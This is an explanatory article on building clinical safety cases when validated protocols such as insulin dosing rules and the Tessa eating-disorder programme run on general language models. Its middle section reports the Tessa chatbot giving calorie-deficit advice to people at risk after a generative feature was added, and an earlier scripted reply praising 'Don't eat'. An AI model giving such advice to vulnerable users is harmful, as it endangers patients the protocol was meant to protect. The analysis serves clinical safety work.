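# Does a safety case survive when a clinically validated protocol runs on a general language model?

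## What a safety case is and what a language model changes

Some health software works from a fixed script. It asks the patient a question, follows a branch that depends on the answer, and shows text that clinicians wrote in advance. These programs deliver cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, check on patients after surgery and calculate doses. A *validated protocol* is a script, questionnaire or decision tree that researchers have tested in patients, usually in a trial.

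Developers now run such protocols on general language models, AI systems that read and write free text, so that patients can answer in their own words. In the resulting *wrapped system*, the protocol is still there, but a language model reads the input, chooses steps or writes the replies. Someone then has to decide whether the wrapped system is safe enough for patients and defend that decision in writing, usually in a safety case.

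### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, high-rise buildings and health care. A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe, for whom and where; evidence in the form of test reports, analyses and records; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

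Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, works through a small example. It concerns a prototype chatbot for patients with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that appears in pregnancy. The chatbot asks for the patient's weight and trimester and applies a rule from clinical guidelines:

total daily insulin = weight in kilograms × *k*, where *k* is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 in the first, second or third trimester.

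The code for this rule is the *deterministic core* of the system, the part that always gives the same output for the same structured input. A separate machine-learned component has to find the weight and the trimester in whatever the patient types. (It is a small model trained for this one task, so the prototype is simpler than a system built on a general language model.)

Aftab went through the conversation message by message and asked what would happen if each one were missing, too small, or something other than expected. The worst result came from a mix-up of units. A patient who weighs 70 kg may type her weight in pounds, 154, and the software may treat the number as kilograms. The chatbot would then recommend about 139 units a day in the third trimester, when the correct dose is 63. The patient could suffer severe hypoglycaemia even though both the rule and the code are correct.

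Reduced to its skeleton, the safety case runs as follows:

- The top claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for calculating a total daily insulin dose, in text conversations with patients who have gestational diabetes.
- The argument is that this holds if every hazard in the log is under control. The log has two hazards: a wrong dose, and no dose at all.
- For the wrong dose there are several sub-claims. The chatbot asks for the weight in kilograms. The patient confirms the values before the calculation. The calculation code is correct. The language component scores at least 95% on a standard accuracy measure for extracting weight and trimester. The component can also detect when it is unsure.
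- The evidence includes a test report for the calculation code and a performance report for the language component.
- For the sub-claim about uncertainty there is no evidence, because the prototype has no such mechanism.

Safety engineers call that last item an undeveloped goal, and Aftab shows it openly in the safety case. It matters because the other controls can all fail together. A range check will reject a weight of 7 kg or 700 kg, but 154 kg is a possible weight, and a patient who has just typed it may well confirm it. Aftab had shown in a different prototype that a warning signal is feasible, but the insulin chatbot lacked that monitor. In the prototype, a classifier's average uncertainty score was 0.098 on familiar kinds of message and 2.025 on unfamiliar ones.

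### Where health software needs one

Two NHS standards make the safety case a routine document in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that deploy it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk proportionately, appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain the safety documents, mainly a hazard log and a clinical safety case report.

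DCB0160 requires a hospital that buys a wrapped system to do its own assessment, not just file the supplier's report. Hazards vary with the setting. For example, Concentric's published *Clinical safety case report*, for an app that handles patients' consent to treatment, includes two hazards that arise only in some deployments.

It is not entirely clear how binding the standards are. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a guide for organisations that deploy health IT, describes DCB0160 as mandatory and adds that buyers routinely check for DCB0129 during procurement. But according to NHS England, the legal duty is still only to "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has created a stricter duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and in February 2026 it allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. Future revisions of the standards will probably use both powers. BMJ Group's *Due to lack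 of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that researchers who revisited a national study of digital clinical safety concluded that NHS organisations in England are "systematically failing to comply".

The current versions also date from 2018, before general language models were in clinical use, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160. Until they are revised, whoever writes the case has to work out what the old headings require for a language model. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) offers one way to fit evidence about AI into the existing hazard log and safety case.

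Other bodies also back safety cases. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), has issued guidance with the International Electrotechnical Commission on assurance cases for health software. "Assurance case" is the wider term, covering security and other properties as well as safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advocates assurance cases for medical devices, as *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

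A safety case differs from a trial report, which gives the average effect of one intervention on one group of patients, compared with some alternative. A safety case can cite that effect as evidence, but it must also address events that a trial of a few hundred people may never contain, such as the patient who types a weight in pounds. A product can also have a sound safety case and benefit no one. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), an article on language models in triage, cites an expert panel's finding that prevailing standards largely monitor safety and process and "do not address effectiveness".

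A device clearance is a regulator's permission to market a device for a stated purpose, not a safety case. Device makers usually support their application with a risk management file, which they write for regulators under ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices. The NHS documents cover clinical risk to patients in a health service, and a clinical safety officer reviews them. A cleared product still needs these documents if a hospital in England wants to deploy it.

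### From a fixed script to generated text

Computer scientists describe a traditional chatbot as a finite-state machine. The program is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has its own text, and each permitted answer leads to a specified next state. The *rule-based version* of a validated protocol is software of this kind.

*Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) starts from a chatbot that psychologists wrote for "Corona Stressfrei", a 2021 Humboldt University of Berlin study of stress during the pandemic, and lays out its flow in eight sections. The chatbot greets the patient and asks how they are. The patient can explore the problem first or go straight to choosing one of three exercises, and then the chatbot says goodbye. This gives six possible routes through the conversation. If every section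 used fixed sentences, nothing a patient typed could add another route, and a clinician could check all six before release and read every word that any patient would see.

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, so nobody has written or approved its sentences beforehand. It uses its instructions and the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment and, in most set-ups, picks one partly at random.

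Wasenmüller and colleagues turned their eight sections into instructions for such a model. Within a section, the model could take the tasks in any order, skip what the patient had already covered, or follow the patient onto another subject and then return. It also determined when a section was complete and which one came next. They gave the model this freedom because they expected turn-by-turn instructions to spoil the conversation.

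One of their printed dialogues shows the effect on a small scale. The script's first task was to welcome the patient, give a name and say that this was an AI therapist. The model introduced itself as "Dr. Smith, your AI Therapist" and asked how the patient was, a question that belongs to the next section, then asked again when it reached that section. None of this is dangerous, but a clinician reviewing fixed text could have removed the "Dr." before release. The test consisted of 100 conversations with simulated patients, so it helps show whether the design works at all, but not how it would affect real people.

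Accepting free text is as much of a change as generating it. A menu with four buttons has four possible inputs, but a text box has no practical limit, and patients will combine symptoms, questions and asides in ways that no developer has tried. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, adds that uncertainty about what a generative device can output may make it hard to confirm the limits of its intended use. A safety case starts from a stated use, so unclear limits on that use weaken the top claim even before the evidence is considered.

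A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that the model will pass it again, as it would for a rule-based version. Developers can turn the randomness down, but this may not remove it. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) ran six language models five times each on the same 240 transcripts with randomness set close to the minimum, and most of the scores still varied slightly between runs.

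A medical application usually runs on a *foundation model*, a general model that many products share, supplied by a different company. The FDA paper observes that generative products may rely on models that are meant to change "rapidly and often" and that are not themselves medical devices. A supplier's update can therefore alter a wrapped system even when its developer has not changed the code. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that classical safety cases fail to capture this kind of change, and its templates include one for model updates.

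Nobody can read every possible reply in advance, so evidence about the model's text has to come from samples. Published work on language models in health care often supplies this part of a safety case. For example, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors that models make when they summarise medical text.

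Lim and colleagues, at the company Ufonia and the University of York, went further for software that takes a patient's history. They listed 17 types of patient input, 28 behaviours the software should show in response, and 40 hazardous ways it could depart from them. One language model then played the patient and another judged the conversation for hazards. The judge caught 99.9% of the hazardous transcripts in a test set, while clinicians caught 95%. Both wrongly flagged about one safe transcript in six. However, the test set was synthetic, and a language model had planted the hazards, which may be easier to spot than those that arise unprompted.

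The main experiment comprised 2,100 simulated dialogues across five models, ten clinical areas and 14 hazards. If they were spread evenly, each combination had three dialogues. Three dialogues without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate above 60%. The pooled figures are stronger evidence, provided that failures in one clinical area resemble those in another.

### One protocol, two products

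Trial evidence applies to the artefact that patients used. In the *original trial*, the study that tested the protocol before any language model was involved, that artefact was a particular set of sentences and branches, delivered in a particular way. The wrapped system keeps some parts of it, perhaps the questions, the order of steps or the dosing rule, and replaces others. It is therefore a different artefact, and sharing the protocol's name is not enough for the trial result to apply to it.

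One example is Dora, Ufonia's telephone agent for routine follow-up calls. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), which builds an assurance case for the ethics of the agent, cites early results from calls after cataract surgery. Compared with the judgments of an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's decisions, its recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% (it caught 94% of the patients who needed attention) and a specificity of 86% (it correctly identified 86% of those who did not). By 2026 Dora combined large language models with deterministic controls, according to AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026). The current version may perform as well or better, but results from the version that made the earlier calls cannot establish that.

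A claim that a wrapped system is "clinically validated" tends to merge three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

**Is the content still sound?** The content is sound if the protocol's questions, thresholds and advice, as written, are still good medicine. Using a language model does not make the multipliers 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 any less correct. Earlier trials and guidelines remain relevant as long as the developer has carried the content over intact, which is worth checking because turning a script into instructions for a model involves rewriting it.

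**Does the system still deliver the protocol?** *Protocol fidelity* is the degree to which the wrapped system takes the steps and conveys the content that the protocol prescribes. Correct content does not guarantee correct delivery. The insulin chatbot had a correct rule but gave more than twice the correct dose. An original trial of fixed software provides almost no evidence of fidelity in the wrapped system, because the trial did not include the language model, which is the component most likely to fail. Only tests of the new product can provide that evidence.

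**Do patients still benefit, without new harm?** Faithful delivery makes benefit more likely but does not guarantee it. Lim and colleagues point out that a consultation's therapeutic value can come partly from how it is conducted, not only from the information exchanged. Generated replies might hold patients' attention longer than fixed text and so improve on the trial result. They might also cause harms that the fixed text could not, as when Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, gave users dieting advice. The direct way to find out is to observe patients using the wrapped system. How much of this a developer can reasonably skip depends on what produced the benefit in the original trial.

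## Listing what the original trial showed and what each result depended on

A trial's headline result, such as "the chatbot reduced risk factors for eating disorders", usually combines several findings of different kinds. Each finding depended on something about the product, the patients or the setting, and a language model may break one of these conditions but not the others. Whoever writes the safety case therefore lists each result of the original trial separately, with the condition it depended on, and checks whether the wrapped system still meets that condition.

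The chatbot Tessa is a good case to practise on. Researchers tested a rule-based version in a large randomised trial. The supplier later added generated answers, and Tessa went offline in 2023 after giving dieting advice.

### The trial of the rule-based version

Tessa delivered a programme called Body Positive. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers adapted it from Student Bodies, an online course that uses cognitive behavioural therapy to prevent eating disorders. Student Bodies worked better with a human moderator, but moderators are expensive, and the developers hoped a chatbot could do part of their work. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight sessions in a fixed order, on subjects such as the thin ideal, media images, exercise and bingeing.

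Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomised 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot (352 women) or a waiting list (348) and followed both groups for six months. They focused mainly on two risk factors: concern about weight and shape, and "thin-ideal internalization", which is how far a woman has adopted thinness as her own standard.

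Concern about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group (effect size *d* = −0.20 at three months and −0.19 at six). The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is small. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list did. The groups did not differ on thin-ideal internalization, depression or anxiety. Overall eating disorder symptoms fell more in the chatbot group at three months (*d* = −0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six.

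At six months, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). At that ratio, if 90% of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder, about 95% of the chatbot group would have too.

A waiting list is a weak comparison. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Hospitalist (2022) that using one makes it hard to know how the chatbot compares with other interventions. The inventory should therefore record the trial's result as evidence that the chatbot was better than nothing for six months.

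### What each kind of finding relied on

The soundness of the content depended on the programme's text and on medical knowledge, not on software. Body Positive's content has support from more than one trial, because earlier studies had linked moderated versions of Student Bodies to moderate improvements in attitudes to weight and eating. But the Tessa trial tested the programme as a whole, so it can't show how much the session on media images contributed. A developer who drops or rewrites that session therefore can't work out how much of the effect remains.

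A sentence that a clinician has approved can still be harmful, depending on what the user typed before it. Before the trial's results came out, Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of the rule-based Tessa, along with the chatbot's replies. At one point Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal and then praised whatever the user typed. When one user typed "Don't eat", Tessa replied with "pat yourself on the back". The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which no longer rewarded the answer but did not address it either.

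So a clinician who approves a fixed script approves each sentence for a particular point in the conversation, based on a guess about what users will have just typed. The researchers tested their guesses by reading transcripts every month, which took up to 60 hours over half a year. After many changes, they found only minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. This finding relied on a closed set of replies and a record of what real users type. A language model that writes its own text has no closed set of replies, but the record is still useful because a developer can feed the same comments to the wrapped system as test inputs.

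Efficacy depended on who took part, what the chatbot was compared with, how much participants used it and how it replied. Body Positive was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one, and the researchers encouraged them to complete two conversations a week. If a wrapped system keeps the script but reaches older users, men or people who are already ill, one of the conditions behind the effect size no longer holds, whichever language model it uses.

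An adverse-event rate would have depended on all of that, and on whether the researchers looked for harm and how many people they observed. The abstract of the Tessa trial gives no such rate. If the researchers had looked for serious harm in all 352 chatbot users and found none, the upper 95% limit on the true rate would have been about 0.85%, using the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of people observed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the US charity that later offered Tessa to the public, counted 5,289 users, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*. At a rate of 0.85%, about 45 of them would have been seriously harmed. A trial of this size would therefore have provided little evidence about rare harms even if it had found none, with or without a language model.

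When the script includes a questionnaire, its measurement properties matter. Tessa's developers defined high risk as a score of 47 or more out of 100 on the Weight Concerns Scale. That threshold is meaningful only because everyone answers the same five questions with the same answer choices.

### Three questions from device regulators

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, has a scheme that helps to sort these lines. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts:

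- **Valid clinical association:** is there a well-founded link between the software's output and the condition it targets?
- **Analytical validation:** does the software turn its input into accurate, reliable and precise output?
- **Clinical validation:** does using that output achieve the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care?

In the insulin chatbot from the previous section, the dosing rule is based on a valid clinical association, but confusing pounds with kilograms is a failure of analytical validation.

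Valid clinical association can carry over to a wrapped system because it is a fact about medicine and does not depend on who wrote the code. But it carries over only for the outputs the protocol defines. For example, good evidence that certain exercises reduce concern about weight does not support an answer the model composes about calories.

A developer has to repeat analytical validation for every part of the product that the model affects. The IMDRF definition includes repeatability, which is almost automatic in a rule-based version but not in a language model. Old test results remain valid for a deterministic core as long as neither its code nor the form of its input has changed.

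For clinical validation, IMDRF accepts existing data from studies with the same intended use, existing data from a different intended use if the developer can justify the extrapolation, or new data. Clinical validation presupposes that the software's output is already "accurate, reliable, and precise", so a wrapped system must pass analytical validation before the old clinical data can support it. This applies even to Tessa, which might seem to qualify under the first option because adding generated answers changed the software but not its intended use.

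The scheme has no legal force of its own. European Commission guidance on medical software has the same three parts. The FDA withdrew its version in January 2026, according to the trade guide *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026). Clinical evaluation remains a step in IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). Whatever its status, the scheme is useful for an inventory because it keeps evidence about medicine from being mistaken for evidence about software.

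### Borrowing strength from an earlier trial

The IMDRF document in effect allows extrapolation "where it can be justified", but gives few details of what would justify it. Implementation science, the study of how proven treatments reach routine use, has a fuller account. In *"Scaling-out" evidence-based interventions to new populations or new health care delivery systems*, Aarons, Sklar and colleagues (2017) ask when a programme can keep its evidence-based status in new circumstances without another full trial. They call this "scaling-out" and distinguish three types. The delivery system changes in type I, the population in type II, and both in type III.

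They argue that a scaled-out programme can sometimes "borrow strength" from the earlier trial if three premises hold:

- The programme keeps its core elements, the parts that are necessary for the effect.
- Those elements still work through the same mechanism.
- The organisation that delivers the programme has enough support to deliver it as intended, to enough people.

One of their examples is Familias Unidas, a parenting programme for Hispanic families originally designed for middle schools. It appears to work by improving communication between parents and children, mainly in families where communication was poor. A primary care clinic that enrolled similar families and measured the same improvement in communication could reasonably expect the later health benefits too, without measuring them all again.

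How much new evidence to collect depends on the type of move. Aarons and colleagues describe four levels: no new data (level 0), proxy measures, such as staff rating their own fidelity (level 1), direct measurement, such as independent ratings (level 2), and a full randomised trial (level 3). For type I, they would typically want direct evidence that the new system delivers the programme as planned, but no new data on health outcomes. For type III, they would also want data on health outcomes, at level 2 or 3.

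A developer can plausibly classify a wrapped system as type I, with the same patients, the same protocol and a new channel, if the language model only works out which of four prewritten answers a patient meant. That classification is much less plausible if the model writes the replies, because doing so changes the programme itself. The delivery systems in the 2017 paper are schools, clinics and social services, and when those change, people still decide the programme's content. When a model composes the text, somebody has to test the premises about core elements and mechanism instead of assuming them.

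To test them, the developer needs a candidate for the mechanism. Tessa's trial suggests concern about weight and shape, which improved, rather than thin-ideal internalization, which did not. This evidence is not conclusive, because a chatbot can improve a risk factor and prevent illness without the improvement causing the prevention.

The framework also addresses only whether a benefit will recur, and it judges that largely by averages, which can hide rare harms. If a wrapped system delivered the protocol faithfully to 999 users and told the thousandth to stop eating, the averages for fidelity and the intermediate outcome would hardly change. Aarons and colleagues compare scaling-out to prescribing an approved drug for an unapproved use, where nobody can give assurances about safety, but their levels of evidence don't cover new harms separately. Their argument is also conceptual, and they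 left the statistical tests for a later paper. A safety case can use borrowed strength to support its claim of benefit but needs separate evidence about harm.

### When the protocol is a questionnaire

Questionnaires have the best-developed rules, because trial sponsors have spent years moving them from paper to screens. Coons, Gwaltney and colleagues (2009), in *Recommendations on Evidence Needed to Support Measurement Equivalence*, set out the first version for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They recommend more evidence the more the move could alter the content or meaning of the questions. After a minor change, it may be enough to interview patients about how they understand the items and check that they can use the device. For a moderate change, they recommend a study comparing scores from the two versions. For a substantial change, they recommend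 full psychometric testing, much as for a new questionnaire.

The current rules are looser. *Updated Recommendations on Evidence Needed to Support Measurement Comparability* (O'Donohoe, Reasner, Kovacs and their task force, 2023) concludes that no further testing is necessary if enough evidence of comparability exists and the developer follows best practice for a "faithful migration". ISPOR's *Global Expert Panel Publishes New Guidance on Measurement Comparability* (2023) explains that studies had repeatedly found comparable results from paper and electronic versions.

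A developer cannot assume that this exemption covers a language model. It rests on studies that compared ways of presenting a questionnaire whose meaning stayed the same, whereas a model may paraphrase a question, change the order or discuss the answer. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* found that the structure of this nine-item depression questionnaire held across administration formats in a large Argentine sample. But Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, argue against assuming the same of scores that a language model collects, and recommend treating those scores as provisional until equivalence studies are available.

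HopeBot, one of the chatbots they mention, now has a study of roughly this kind. The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to ask the nine questions in order, clarify vague replies and assign each reply to one of the four standard answers, and ordinary code adds up the score. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 132 adults in Britain and China both the standard form and the chatbot. The two sets of scores agreed closely (the intraclass correlation was 0.92, where 1 is perfect), and HopeBot's scores were neither higher nor lower on average.

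The results for individuals are less reassuring. Only 45% of participants got the same total on both versions, and 28% scored in a neighbouring severity category. The 95% limits of agreement were about four points either way, on a scale from 0 to 27 where most categories are five points wide. This is probably good enough for research on group averages, but if a clinic acts on a cut-off score, some patients will get different care depending on which version they used. Totals can also match while answers to the single question about suicidal thoughts differ, so a safety case should examine that question separately.

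It is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from the model. Everyone completed the standard form first and the chatbot version in the same session, so participants could remember their answers, which would raise agreement. But nobody completed the standard form twice, so the study cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the normal variation in people's answers. A second group that repeated the standard form would have shown how large that variation was.

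HopeBot keeps the original items and scoring. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* describes a conversion of a seven-item depression inventory that changes more. For the item on self-criticism, the model asks three new questions and infers a score from the free-text answers. This looks like a substantial modification by the 2009 standard, and the original validation studies support little beyond the choice of topics.

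### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

Tessa, supplied by Cass (formerly X2AI), went live on NEDA's website in February 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

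Tessa had drawn complaints earlier. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, said her team had not written it. Rauws also described an incident in early 2023 that did involve the generative feature, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident he meant.

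The two organisations disagree about who authorised the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract and, according to Futurism, citing an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, that Cass never acted outside that contract. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Scripps News, in *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, that the cause seemed to be a bug or "a feature turned on". None of these reports quotes the contract. Both sides could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and NEDA never understood that to include generated text.

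Users in 2023 were using a different product from the one in the trial, and the organisation that offered it says it did not know the product had changed. These points are undisputed, and they matter more to a safety case than the dispute does. None of the accounts describes anyone testing the new feature on people at risk before it went live.

### Tessa's findings after the change

The inventory for Tessa would look like this:

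| Finding | What it relied on | After the supplier's change |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's content is sound | Sessions as the clinicians wrote them | Stands for the scripted sessions only |
| Replies are fit for users at risk | A closed set of replies and regular transcript review | Broken |
| Less concern about weight and shape | Women at risk but not ill; scripted replies throughout | Stands for the rule-based version; unproven for the new one |
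| Higher odds of staying free of a disorder | The same | Unproven for women at risk; inapplicable to people who are already ill |
| No detectable effect on thin-ideal internalization, depression or anxiety | The same | Still gives no basis for claiming these benefits |
| Adverse-event rate | No rate in the trial's abstract | Nothing to carry over |
| A score of 47 marks high risk | Five fixed questions with fixed answers | Stands as long as the model does not ask the questions |

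The rule-based Tessa's inability to deal with unexpected comments and questions was a safety control, though nobody had listed it as one. Chan and colleagues regarded it as the chatbot's most common problem. They worked around it with a reply saying that Tessa had no good answer, which sent the user back to the script. This frustrated users, but it also left questions about losing weight unanswered. The supplier's new feature removed both the frustration and the protection. An inventory should therefore include what the original product refused or failed to do, because the trial's safety record may partly depend on it. Some developers still accept this limitation. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot in public use.

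The population condition had probably already failed when Tessa first went public. Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist before the launch that NEDA would offer the chatbot to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as those at high risk. KFF Health News later described Tessa as a tool for people with eating disorders who never receive treatment. The later upgrade also changed how the programme was delivered. Aarons and colleagues class a change in both population and delivery as type III, for which they would want new data on health outcomes. Washington University's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization*, a separate trial, is for adults with clinical or subclinical disorders.

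The argument over the snack advice also affects the inventory. If Rauws is right, unsafe text entered the product without generative AI, so the condition should have been that the research team wrote and reviewed the replies, not just that they were prewritten. If Rauws is wrong, the new feature was already giving diet tips seven months before the shutdown.

For a woman at risk who worked through the eight sessions and asked few questions, the experience may have been much the same as in the trial, and the small effect on weight and shape concerns may well have persisted. This is a guess, because nobody measured it. Even if the effect did persist, it would not justify the product, because an average benefit of that size is compatible with serious harm to a few users.

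The published figures are not enough to work out how common the harmful advice was. Thompson told VentureBeat that "off messaging" occurred in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, during a surge in traffic that she attributed partly to people trying to trick the chatbot. That is about 25 messages. She did not say what counted as off-message or how many of the messages were generated rather than scripted. If only one message in 50 was generated, those 25 would be 5% of the generated messages. No one has published a count of conversations with the new feature or of people it harmed, or a comparable figure for the rule-based version, which had also produced harmful replies.

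## Working out what the language model is allowed to decide

Tessa's supplier added one feature that used a language model, and most of the trial's findings no longer applied to the product. Other ways of adding a language model preserve far more. How much of the evidence still applies depends mainly on which decisions the developer gives the model.

One insulin trial is useful for comparing the options because participants reported their blood glucose by speaking. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or a voice application on an Amazon smart speaker. Each day, participants in the voice group reported a fasting glucose reading and their recent insulin use, and the application gave them their next dose. It calculated the dose using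 fixed rules and settings that the participant's clinician had approved.

After eight weeks, 81% of the voice group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Insulin adherence averaged 83% in the voice group and 50% in usual care, and distress about diabetes fell in the voice group but rose in usual care. Both groups had mild episodes of low blood sugar (11 and 10), and neither had a severe one. But only 16 people used the application, so seeing no severe episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

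The application contained no language model. Suppose a developer now adds one.

### Five designs and one message

A patient on 20 units a day says, "One eighteen this morning. Felt a bit shaky last night, though." The protocol has one field for the fasting reading and another for symptoms of low blood sugar. In this example, it keeps the dose the same at 118 mg/dL, but if the patient reports symptoms, it first requires the meter reading from when they occurred.

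In a *form-filling* design, the model only turns the message into structured data, such as "glucose 118, symptoms yes." The old software does the rest, including wording the question about last night. The insulin app UpDoc appears to work roughly this way, since FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that computes instructions from a clinician's settings. The trial's findings on dosing still apply as long as the model fills in the form correctly. If it records 118 but leaves out the shakiness, the patient never gets the follow-up question. The findings on adherence and distress probably still apply too, because patients hear the same sentences as in the trial.

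A *rewording* design also lets the model rephrase approved text. "What did your meter show when you felt shaky?" might become "Sorry to hear that! Did you happen to check your sugar?" The new version is friendlier, but a patient can answer it with yes when the protocol needs a number. The dosing findings depend on a second condition, that the rewrite keeps every number and instruction. The findings on adherence and distress no longer apply directly. Nayak and colleagues did not compare their application with another that used similar dosing software, so we don't know how much the spoken interface contributed.

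With *routing*, the model chooses the next step in the tree. It might treat mild shakiness as small talk and go straight to the goodbye. Every sentence the patient hears may still be one that a clinician approved, but for a different point in the conversation. In the trial, the application dealt with all 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar by reducing the dose, which it could do only because the check-in had collected the facts. That result does not carry over to routing by the model without new tests.

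Some developers skip the tree and paste the whole protocol, including the dosing table, into the model's instructions. In this *free-writing* design, the model reads the message, looks up 118 in the table and writes the reply, and no separate code computes the dose. The trial then supports only the claim that the protocol is worth following. Every claim about what the system does needs new evidence, even though the reply may well be correct.

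Finally, the model may answer *open questions* alongside the script. Suppose the patient adds, "Should I eat something before bed so it doesn't happen again?" The protocol has no branch for this, so the model supplies the medical content as well as the words. The trial provides no evidence about that answer. It still supports the scripted turns as far as their own design allows, but an open answer can undermine them. A patient who learns that shakiness can mean too much insulin may cut her own dose, regardless of the protocol's instructions. Tessa's upgrade was of this kind, and a developer can add open answers to any of the other four designs.

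### The argument in symbols

Let *f* be the tested protocol and *x* its correct input, meaning the entries a careful clerk would make on the form after hearing the patient. Let *u* be the patient's message and *g*(*u*) the form entries the model produces from it. A form-filling system then computes *f*(*g*(*u*)).

If *g*(*u*) = *x*, the system does exactly what the tested protocol would have done, and the evidence about *f* applies. An action that differs from *f*(*x*) can therefore occur only when the model has misread the message:

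P(*f*(*g*(*u*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ P(*g*(*u*) ≠ *x*)

So the chance of a wrong action is at most the chance of misreading a message. This greatly simplifies the safety case, because misreading is fairly easy to test. Each message has a correct set of entries, and people can label thousands of messages in advance.

"Wrong" here means only "different from the protocol". The bound doesn't cover a patient who misreads her own meter, or one for whom the protocol's dose is a bad idea. In the trial, participants used *f* by speaking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, so the results already include the effects of any speech errors Alexa made. The developer has to show that the new reader is at least as accurate as Alexa.

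The bound also applies to a single message. Participants in the voice group logged data on an average of 50 days. If each check-in has a 1% chance of being misread and errors are independent, about 40% of patients will have at least one misreading over 50 check-ins. An error can also affect later doses, because each new dose is based on the previous one.

The relevant error rate is per field rather than per word. In a spoken system, errors can arise when a speech recogniser produces the transcript or when the language model extracts the fields from it. In one example from *Beyond WER* (2026), a stress test of software that writes clinical notes, noise turns pain "for the last two hours" into "two days", a one-word error that makes an urgent problem look less urgent. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues found in *WER is Unaware* (2025) that the usual word-level measures correlated poorly with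 clinicians' judgments of how much an error mattered. Error rates also depend on the setting. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems, every system got at least 38.7% of words wrong when other people were talking in the background.

### A reading that is wrong by one digit

Endotext's *Forced Titration Algorithm*, from an online endocrinology textbook, can serve as *f*. It adjusts the daily dose of long-acting insulin according to fasting glucose over the past three days:

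| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Change in dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Any reading below 80 | Cut by 2–4 |
| 80–130 | 0 |
| 130–159 | +2 |
| 160–189 | +4 |
| 190–220 | +6 |
| Over 220 | +8 |

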